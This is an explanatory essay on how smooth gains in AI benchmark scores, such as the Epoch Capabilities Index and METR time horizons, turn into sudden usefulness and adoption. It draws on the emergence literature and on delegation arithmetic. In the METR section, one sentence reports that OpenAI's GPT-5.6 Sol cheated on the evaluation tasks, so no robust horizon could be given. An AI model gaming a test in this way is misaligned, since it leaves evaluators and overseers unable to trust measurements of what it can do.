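# How steady gains in AI capability produce sudden usefulness, adoption and public surprise

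## How capability, usefulness, use and attention differ

Since 2023, AI models' best scores on standard tests have risen fairly smoothly, but public experience of AI has been much more uneven. ChatGPT seemed to appear suddenly in November 2022, and in the winter of 2025 to 2026 many programmers felt that coding agents (programs that write, run and correct software with little supervision) had started to work almost overnight.

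One explanation for why steady gains in scores come with bursts of use is that people ignore a tool while it is worse than what they already do, and take it up once it is good, reliable, cheap or easy enough. A model that improves by the same amount every month can therefore be useless for a given task for years and then become worth using within a release or two. If many people reach that point at about the same time, use surges. If the public notices the surge but missed the earlier gains, it looks like a breakthrough, even though nothing unusual happened to the technology that month.

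### Four quantities

Capability is what a model can do, as measured by tests. Usefulness is whether the model is worth using for a particular person and task, given its price, the errors the person must catch and the effort of asking. A usefulness threshold is the level of capability at which the model becomes worth using for that person and task. Use is how many people work with the model, and how much. Attention, or salience, is how much public notice AI gets at a given time.

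Capability and usefulness are easy to confuse, but they can rise at different rates. The Remote Labor Index, a test from the Center for AI Safety, measures the share of real freelance projects (architecture, video, data analysis and so on) that an AI agent completes at a quality a paying client would accept. When the test was released, the best agent managed 2.5%. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 twelve days apart. They are less than five points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. That gap is about four months of progress at the recent rate, yet Fable 5's share of acceptable projects was nearly double that of Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 scores slightly above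 Opus 4.8 on the Epoch index, though within the margin of error, but did worse on the freelance work. Some of the rise from 2.5% also came from a better harness, the software that gives a model tools, files and instructions.

A model with a top score can also fall short of what an employer wants. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, tested six models on Epoch's own work tasks. None of them, including the two that topped the index that November, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

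Price and ease of use also affect usefulness. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol scores within 0.5 points of Astra on a coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. This is the vendor's own comparison, but it illustrates how a buyer held back by price could find a model worth buying even when the best available quality has not improved. A strong model can also be less useful because it is hard to work with. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most user feedback on Astra was negative, with the model solving extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what the user wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more to do to make its models pleasant to work with.

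### How a smooth rise turns into a jump

Each of these quantities can jump while the one before it changes smoothly. For a single user and task, whether the AI is useful is a yes-or-no decision, so it becomes useful at a particular moment, even if its capability improves gradually.

How suddenly people take up a useful tool depends on how much their minimum standards vary. Suppose a tool's quality rises by one point a month, from 50 to 60, and each of a hundred people will use it once it reaches their minimum. If everyone's minimum is 55, nobody uses the tool in the fourth month and all hundred use it in the fifth. If the minimums are spread evenly between 50 and 60, ten more people start each month, and use rises as steadily as quality. Use surges only if the minimums are close together or if something else, such as a launch, a price cut or word of mouth, prompts many people to start at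 the same time.

Public attention is only loosely related to use. A product that is easy to demonstrate can get heavy news coverage while few people use it for work, and use can grow inside companies for months without anybody writing about it.

*Gradually, then Suddenly* (2024), by the business-school professor Ethan Mollick, states the argument clearly for a general audience. It starts with digital cameras, which stayed a niche product until their pictures were about as good as a Polaroid's. Early in 2024, Mollick asked GPT-4 to do a job like turning figures in an old PDF into a graph, and it did it poorly. By June, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both did this kind of job almost flawlessly, and he decided to use AI for such tasks from then on. His other example is about ease of use. OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which writes and runs small programs inside a chat, had been available for over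 a year and had more features than artifacts, Anthropic's new equivalent. But artifacts were quicker and more interactive, which was enough to persuade him to use them.

People who use the threshold argument tend to forget Mollick's caution that it is hard to measure when an AI model crosses a threshold, and that the judgement is often a matter of "experience and vibes". He and many others felt that Claude 3.5 Sonnet understood complex language in a way that GPT-4o did not, although the two scored about the same on many benchmarks and are 1.2 points apart on the ECI. This is a weakness in the argument, because if the only sign of a threshold is that people suddenly started using something, any surge in use would confirm the theory and no evidence could disprove it. A proper test needs a threshold that was set before the surge. Mollick's advice to keep a list of tasks that AI almost manages,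 and to try them again with each new model, goes some way towards this.

### Continuous growth can be fast

Growth can be continuous and still too fast for anyone to adjust to. A quantity that doubles every four months, for example, grows without jumps but is sixty-four times as large after two years. A forecaster may therefore expect a continuous takeoff (growth to very powerful AI in which slightly weaker systems always come first) and also expect it to be fast.

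In a 2026 essay for One Useful Thing, Mollick says that an organisation that wrote its AI plan before the winter of 2025 was describing a system good for a couple of hours of work, and that a few months later a single prompt could yield sixteen hours or more. He says people experience "a steady doubling of capability as a series of shocks". But he also says that the main measures of AI's ability to do real work are growing faster than exponentially. People can therefore be surprised because they misjudge a steady trend, or because the trend itself has sped up, which would surprise even those who had extrapolated the old one correctly.

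A trend break is a change in a measured series that the earlier data did not predict. It can be a jump in level or a change in slope. After a jump, the line is higher but keeps its old slope, so the gain happens only once. A change in slope may be invisible at first, but the gap from the old line grows every month. Telling the two apart requires a measure that covers several years on one scale.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

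A single benchmark is a poor measure of capability. Models score near zero while a test is too hard and near 100% once it is too easy, and different tests rank the same models differently. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* listed it at 69.9% on a coding test, compared with 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On a test of business workflows, Gemini led 53.9% to 51.4%.

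The ECI joined nearly 40 benchmarks at its launch. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that places models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. Researchers from Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded that work and took part in it, as Anson Ho disclosed on Epoch's site. The statistics are those of item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is then:

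expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch's example compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of odd machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. If capability rises steadily by 14 points a year, that takes about two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

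Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone. Models tested on both older and newer benchmarks link the two ends of the scale. The scores don't determine where the scale starts or how big a point is, so Epoch sets both by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score means nothing by itself, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains, but differences between models and changes in the slope of the trend are meaningful.

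The index shares the flaws of the benchmark scores it combines. Developers can tune models to well-known benchmarks and publish only flattering scores, which Epoch AI tries to offset with its own tests and independent leaderboards. The index also averages abilities that develop at different speeds into one number. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a rebuilt version with human baselines, found that in summer 2026 the best models matched skilled generalists on agentic tasks, while human experts still led on fluid intelligence.

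### What the frontier shows

The frontier is the best score any model has reached by a given date. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI drew one straight line through the record-setting models without reasoning and another through the record-setting reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The line for non-reasoning models rises by about 6 points a year, and the line for reasoning models by 14. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

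| Release | Model | ECI score | Epoch's line at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 123.0 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 131.1 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

At the break, the trend both jumped and steepened. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was about 4.7 points above the other, roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 the gap between the reasoning line and an extension of the old one was about 18 points, mostly because of the steeper slope. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon measured by the research group METR, which is the length of task (in skilled-human time)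 that a model completes half the time. If that ratio has held, the old rate of 6 points a year means a doubling every ten months, and the new rate of 14 means one about every four months.

The date of the break is less certain than its existence. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, using scores back to December 2021, put it in April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024, and found that growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. That analysis forced the two lines to meet, so it could not represent a jump, which may have made the estimated date too early. But a single line also seems to fit the non-reasoning models poorly. The frontier gained only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, while the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 over the following year. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* similarly argues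 that the faster trend began around February or March 2024, months before o1-preview, and that it includes several models without built-in reasoning. Reasoning models are probably only part of the cause of the faster growth.

It is also unclear how general the speed-up is. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. The pair of straight lines did best overall, but several smoothly accelerating curves came close. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed none. The first three lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and laboratories have concentrated their training.

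*General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions determine the intervals on the ECI, much as they do for IQ, so a step from 100 to 110 need not equal one from 140 to 150. This is a fair reason to doubt that progress is linear, since stretching the top of the scale would turn a straight line into a curve. But a smooth stretch cannot create a sudden jump or a sharp bend at a single date, so the objection weakens the case for a break less than it weakens the case for constant progress on either side of it.

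The latest scores are consistent with the steeper line. On 1 September 2026 Claude Fable 5 had held the record for twelve weeks. Its score was almost three points below the extended line and close to the lower edge of Epoch's 90% range for a new record at that date. By mid-November Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index. The line reaches 168 in mid-November and 170 at the end of the year, but Epoch changed the index's statistical method on 4 November, so newer scores will not be strictly comparable with the line.

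The index's slope thus did change, most likely in 2024. The change came more than a year after ChatGPT's launch and more than a year before the winter when coding agents caught on.

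## Why a smooth average score can hide sudden success on single tasks

The Epoch index averages many benchmarks, and each benchmark averages many questions. A person deciding whether to use a model usually cares about one kind of question, and the success rate on those questions can change differently from the average.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), published by Anthropic researchers before ChatGPT came out, contrasts a language model's loss with its skill at particular tasks. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. It falls along a very regular curve as a developer adds parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), training data and computing power, so the developer can estimate the gain from a larger model before paying to train it. Skill at a particular task is less regular, and can stay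 near zero over a huge range of model sizes and then climb steeply.

Arithmetic is a clear example. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version scored 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models show a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. Every Gopher model below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion version scored 60%. The jump was smaller for a family of Google models that write programs. The share of their programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model doubled in size, after hardly changing over the previous hundredfold increase.

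The models in these examples are far apart in size. The two largest GPT-3 models differ thirteenfold, and with no model in between, nobody could tell whether the ability to add appeared suddenly or improved steeply but continuously. Ganguli and colleagues compare performance on single tasks to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a whole season. The comparison explains how erratic scores on single tasks can coexist with a smooth average, but not why the score on one task would stay flat and then rise sharply.

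### The arithmetic of averaging

The formula that Epoch applies to whole benchmarks also works for a single task. Write p for the chance of success, θ for the model's ability, z for the task's difficulty and d for its slope. Rearranging the formula then gives:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = d(θ − z)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Equal steps in ability raise the log-odds by equal amounts, but not the success rate. Adding 0.7 to the log-odds raises a success rate of 1% to 2%, which few people would notice, but it raises a success rate of 50% to 67%.

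A model's ability does seem to rise by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern by fitting such a formula to 6,612 saved versions of language models and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. The paper predicts a benchmark score by averaging the curves for the benchmark's questions.

An invented example shows the effect of averaging. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit a year, from 3 to 8, and the model is tested on ten tasks with difficulties 1 through 10, all with a slope of 2.

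| Ability | Success on the task of difficulty 5 | Success on the task of difficulty 7 | Average over all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 0.03% | 25% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.2% | 35% |
| 5 | 50% | 2% | 45% |
| 6 | 88% | 12% | 55% |
| 7 | 98% | 50% | 65% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 88% | 75% |

The average gains ten points every year. Success on the task of difficulty 5 rises from 12% to 88% in two years and barely changes before or after. The average shows nothing unusual in those two years, because every year some task is in the middle of its climb.

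The average is smooth only because the tasks' difficulties are evenly spread. If all ten tasks had a difficulty of 5, the average would match the second column. The average score on a benchmark whose questions are about equally hard will therefore jump much as the score on a single task does.

In this example success is both sudden and predictable. Once the task of difficulty 7 shows a 2% success rate, anyone who knows the slope and the yearly gain can work out that the rate will reach 88% three years later. But two years earlier the rate was 0.03%, and a test of a few hundred questions would almost certainly have recorded zero. It would also have recorded zero for a task of difficulty 20, so the scores would not have shown that the first task was five years from being easy and the second was far out of reach.

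### Whether the scoring creates the jump

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their dozens of examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. But Google's PaLM, which had much the same design, later beat chance at 540 billion.

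The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. In one study, fine-tuning on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. Another group soon got the same benefit in smaller models with a different architecture.

On six of the emergent tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the probability small models assigned to the right answer rose with model size while their scores stayed flat. Tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers might therefore hide steady gains. But the researchers judged this "at best an incomplete explanation" of the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right.

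Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way tasks are scored explains most of these sudden jumps. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token has a chance p of being right, and the tokens succeed or fail independently, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability p^L. When p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the chance of getting a 5-token answer entirely right rises from 59% to 95%, while the chance for a 100-token answer rises from about 0.003% to 37%.

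| Chance that each token is right | Exact 5-token answer | Exact 20-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 97% | 86% | 54% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

The rows are spaced roughly equally in the log-odds of getting one token right. Raising per-token accuracy from 70% to 90% removes two-thirds of a model's errors, yet the score on 20-token answers reaches only 12%. The next two steps add 42 and 28 points to that score.

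Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family by asking it to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they gave credit only for an exact match, the larger models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, performance improved steadily with size. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models were right more often than chance. A small test can easily miss this, since a model that is right 1% of the time will score zero on a fifty-question test about three times in five.

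They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which Wei and colleagues had drawn many of their examples. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under two scoring rules. One is exact match, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model rates the correct option as the most probable. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps deliberately. Small image-recognition networks that improved smoothly appeared to improve suddenly when a network got credit only for classifying every picture in a set correctly.

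The assumption that token errors are independent is false, as they acknowledge, and this affects how steep the curve is. Suppose a model gets every token right on the easy half of the answers and 80% of tokens right on the hard half. It still averages 90% per token, but 51% of its 20-token answers are entirely correct instead of 12%. Real errors tend to bunch together on hard questions, so real curves probably start rising earlier and climb less steeply than the table implies.

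### Users who give no partial credit

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that gradual improvement can produce a sudden jump in the score. But a gentler scoring rule doesn't make a wrong answer more useful. A payment won't arrive if one digit of the account number is wrong, and a program may not run if one character is wrong. For jobs like these, exact match is the right way to score, and a rise from 12% to 82% is a real change in how useful the tool is. Mollick's graph from an old PDF is such a job, since one misread figure spoils it. The same multiplication applies to a job with many steps if every step has to succeed.

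Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and say they know of no study of whether people's judgements have thresholds.

In many jobs, partly correct work is still useful. A translator can fix four bad words in a draft and still save time, so each reduction in errors helps. Whether imperfect work is useful depends mainly on how much effort it takes to find and fix a mistake. A programmer whose tests point to the faulty line can use a model that makes too many errors for an accountant who must redo the whole sum to find a wrong digit. The same steady improvement in a model may therefore feel gradual to translators and sudden to accountants.

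Emergent abilities can appear suddenly and still be predictable. Someone who had measured accuracy per token and its rate of improvement could have forecast roughly when exact answers would become common. People were surprised partly because they were tracking a score that stayed at zero until just before then.

### Skills that arrive in jumps

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. It replaced right-or-wrong marking with the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually. Performance still rose sharply only after the model's training loss had fallen below a certain level.

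The statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to count jumps on BIG-Bench is also disputed. It divides the total rise in a score by the size of a typical step. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes it with an example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The statistic for this series is 8.5, too low to count as emergent, although the last step is clearly a jump.

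Training the same model repeatedly gives stronger evidence. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models to do addition from different random starting points. The results fell into separate clusters, whereas a gradually acquired skill should have produced one group around a typical value. The clusters also appeared on a continuous measure, the model's worst loss on any single token, so all-or-nothing scoring alone doesn't explain them.

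Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how abrupt learning of this sort could add up to a smooth loss curve. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently needed skills first. Learning a skill lowers the loss only on text that needs it. If a model goes from hopeless to perfect at something that comes up once in 10,000 predictions, its average loss falls by only a ten-thousandth as much as its loss on those predictions.

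The curve is smooth if text requires the kth most common skill with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. After a model has learned the n most common skills, its remaining avoidable loss is the sum of the frequencies of the skills it lacks, which is approximately proportional to n^−α. If α is 0.4, doubling the number of skills removes about a quarter of that loss, whatever the new skills are.

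Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem made of 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others. To solve a puzzle, a network had to tell whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones was odd or even. Networks went from failing a puzzle to solving it at around a certain size, which differed between puzzles, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly as the networks got larger.

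The pattern is less clean in models trained on real language. In Pythia, a family of open language models, some individual predictions improved sharply at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on more than one skill. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) later proposed a theory in which networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. So a model trained on ordinary text probably learns a few things abruptly and most things gradually. But a useful task may need several skills together, in which case the model can't do it until it has learned them all.

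### How closely anyone can forecast an ability

Ganguli and colleagues report that average loss over a broad range of text deviates only a tiny amount from the fitted curve across several orders of magnitude. Scores on a particular benchmark are harder to forecast than this average, though not nearly as hard as they seemed in 2022.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, attributed part of the apparent suddenness to testing too few models. When only five models span several orders of magnitude of training compute, a steep but smooth curve can look like a sudden jump. They collected 77 open models from 21 families and found that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in scores on standard benchmarks. They then used those three numbers, instead of training compute, to predict performance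 on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Performance on all four followed smooth S-shaped curves.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves only to weaker models, and the curves predicted the stronger models' scores well. Predictions from training compute were much worse, probably because some model families get far more ability out of the same amount of compute. Curves fitted to models no better than GPT-3.5 also predicted GPT-4's scores on agent tests. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, and the predictions for the emergent tasks held up. The main limitation is that the method works only if some of the weaker models already do slightly better than chance.

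*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) partly removes that limitation. The researchers make a test gradually easier, for example by showing the model a worked solution with some of the words blanked out. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models in one family scored around zero until their training compute reached about 10^22 arithmetic operations. With half the words of the solution visible, models with a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%. More help and more compute had similar effects, so the researchers could fit one curve to both and use it to estimate the score with no help.

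One forecast used only models trained with up to 10^20 operations, along with hints from a stronger model. It came within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%, of a model with a thousand times as much compute. An ordinary extrapolation from the same small models missed by 13 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

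These results are good, but they have important limits. The main comparison left out cases in which every model in a family scored zero, so it gives little evidence of how often the method would predict an ability that then fails to appear. Truncated and masked hints need worked solutions, so they can't be used on problems nobody has solved. The forecast is also an amount of compute, not a date, and it applies only within one family of similarly trained models. Commercial developers change their data and training methods with every release, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) lists such differences among the reasons forecasts that work in controlled experiments often fail in practice.

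Chance matters more for a single narrow skill in a single training run than for an average score. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten Pythia models at each size that differed only in their random starting points. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, while all ten learned to at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. Larger models learned earlier on average, but the timing still varied randomly between runs. A model's size therefore helps estimate how likely it is to learn a narrow skill, but gives at best a rough idea of when.

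Looking inside a model during training may allow better forecasts. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models with identical settings and tracked an internal component that models need in order to continue repeated patterns. The component formed across the 30 runs in almost exactly the same order as the ability appeared. The warning typically came about 15% of a training run before the ability. Howe also tested the method on an artificial language designed to mislead it. In the ten runs where Howe had blocked the ability, the component alone gave a false alarm every time, but a stricter rule gave none. This is a preprint by one author on very small models, so it is weak evidence about commercial systems.

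According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how unpredictable sudden leaps in performance are and can't yet tell whether the new methods will make them easier to forecast. The report gives the example of adding large numbers, where scores rose sharply once people prompted models to work step by step. A curve fitted to scores from the old way of using the models would have missed that gain.

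All of these methods also require someone to name the task in advance. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a game built on a version of GPT-3 that its developers had fine-tuned for fantasy role-playing. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject. The developers had unintentionally given them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do.

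## How reliability decides when a long task is worth handing over

An AI agent has many chances to go wrong on a long task, so a small gain in reliability on each step can turn an agent that nearly always fails a day's job into one that usually finishes it. Whether the agent is worth using also depends on how long a person spends explaining the job, checking the result and fixing the failures.

### METR's time horizon

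METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures time horizons with a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program marks the result. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically make about four attempts at a task. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate.

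An agent then attempts each task about six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = c − b·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, c reflects the agent's ability, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the length doubles. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the lengths at which p is 50% and 80%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average b of roughly 0.6. At that slope, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete about 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon should be about 12 minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty, and when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

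GPT-4's 50% horizon was about 4 minutes. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at 14.5 hours, then lowered it to about 12 in March after correcting its method. In May it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June METR couldn't give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if METR left those runs out, and over 270 if cheating counted as success.

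Even a reliable horizon of 16 hours would not mean an agent can do two days of an employee's work. METR's professionals come to each task without context, so they take longer than an employee who already knows the project. Real work is also messier than the tests, and METR found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program grades it.

The same proportional increase in the horizon can also require different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, which predicted results on unseen tasks better. In their fit, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, and difficulty climbs steadily after that. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

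### The half-life model

Toby Ord of Oxford University proposed a simple explanation for the fall in success with length in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. If h is the half-life, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

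p = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The table applies the model to an eight-hour task, assuming a half-life that doubles every four months. The last column gives the success rate under METR's curve with a slope of 0.6.

| Month | 50% horizon | Success on an 8-hour task, half-life model | Success on an 8-hour task, METR's curve |
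|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 6% | 23% |
| 4 | 4 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 8 | 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 16 hours | 71% | 65% |
| 16 | 32 hours | 84% | 77% |

In the half-life model, the agent goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding within a year. On METR's curve, its success rate rises from 23% to 65% over the same year, a large but much less dramatic change. How sudden the improvement feels therefore depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

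Comparing the 80% and 50% horizons tests whether success rates fall with task length as steeply as the half-life model predicts. An 80% chance of success in each of three equal periods gives about a 51% chance overall, so the model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. When Ord wrote, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which he judged to be within the margin of error. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, reports that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap was wider still for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older task suite. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes for it, but METR estimated 27 minutes.

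One model's figures are noisy, and METR's 95% interval for the longer horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. A third of the lower bound is about 36 minutes, not far from 27 minutes. But the error was in the same direction for Claude Opus 4.6, whose February figures were 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%.

### What the shape of the curve can show

Ord withdrew the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra number, k, that lets the failure rate fall (k below 1) or rise (k above 1) during a task. k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

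But tasks that differ in difficulty can produce the same curve. Suppose half the tasks in a suite are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The agent's overall success rate is 45% on four-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour ones. With a single half-life, the eight-hour rate would be 45% squared, or 20%. The failure rate is constant within every task, but it appears to fall because the longer tasks that the agent completes are nearly all easy ones.

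Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of the kind METR fits can rule out a failure rate that rises within tasks, so he also uses repeated runs. If the rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a two-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a four-hour task. If the rate falls, succeeding twice is less likely. Zhao finds no clear sign of a falling rate for any AI model in METR's data. For the five best models in the older data, the evidence suggests that the rate rises.

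That could mean that mistakes accumulate, or only that a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time it takes a person. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint that rests on assumptions the data can't verify. The result weakens in METR's newer data, and disappears there if he keeps only the tasks with human timings. He says settling the question would take experiments on the same task at several lengths.

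Someone deciding what to hand over needs to know why agents fail more often on longer tasks. If failures are random, the person can only pick shorter tasks or check everything, but if some tasks are beyond the agent, the person can learn which ones. METR's account of GPT-5 supports both explanations to some extent. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, around its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that in 83% of all sets of repeated runs, every run had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if task length alone determined the odds of success and runs were independent.

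### When delegation pays

The costs of handing a task over fit in one line. Suppose briefing an agent takes a minutes, checking its work takes v minutes, and doing the task by hand takes H minutes. The agent succeeds with probability p, the check catches every failure, and the person redoes a failed task from scratch. If the agent's fee and the wait are negligible, delegating costs a + v + (1 − p)H on average. That is less than H when:

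p > (a + v) / H

If a one-hour task takes ten minutes to brief and 20 to check, it is worth handing over once the agent succeeds more than 50% of the time. That threshold falls to 25% for a programmer whose tests cut the checking to five minutes, and rises to 92% for an accountant who needs 45 minutes to check the figures. People who use the same models for jobs of the same length can therefore start to find them useful years apart.

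The time saved by delegating grows gradually with reliability, but the decision to delegate can change abruptly. In the one-hour example, delegation wastes six minutes on average when the agent succeeds 40% of the time and saves six minutes when it succeeds 60% of the time. Somebody who decides purely on time should switch from never delegating such tasks to always delegating them as soon as delegation saves any time on average, even though the first gains are tiny. A surge in use at this threshold is therefore a poor measure of how much more work gets done.

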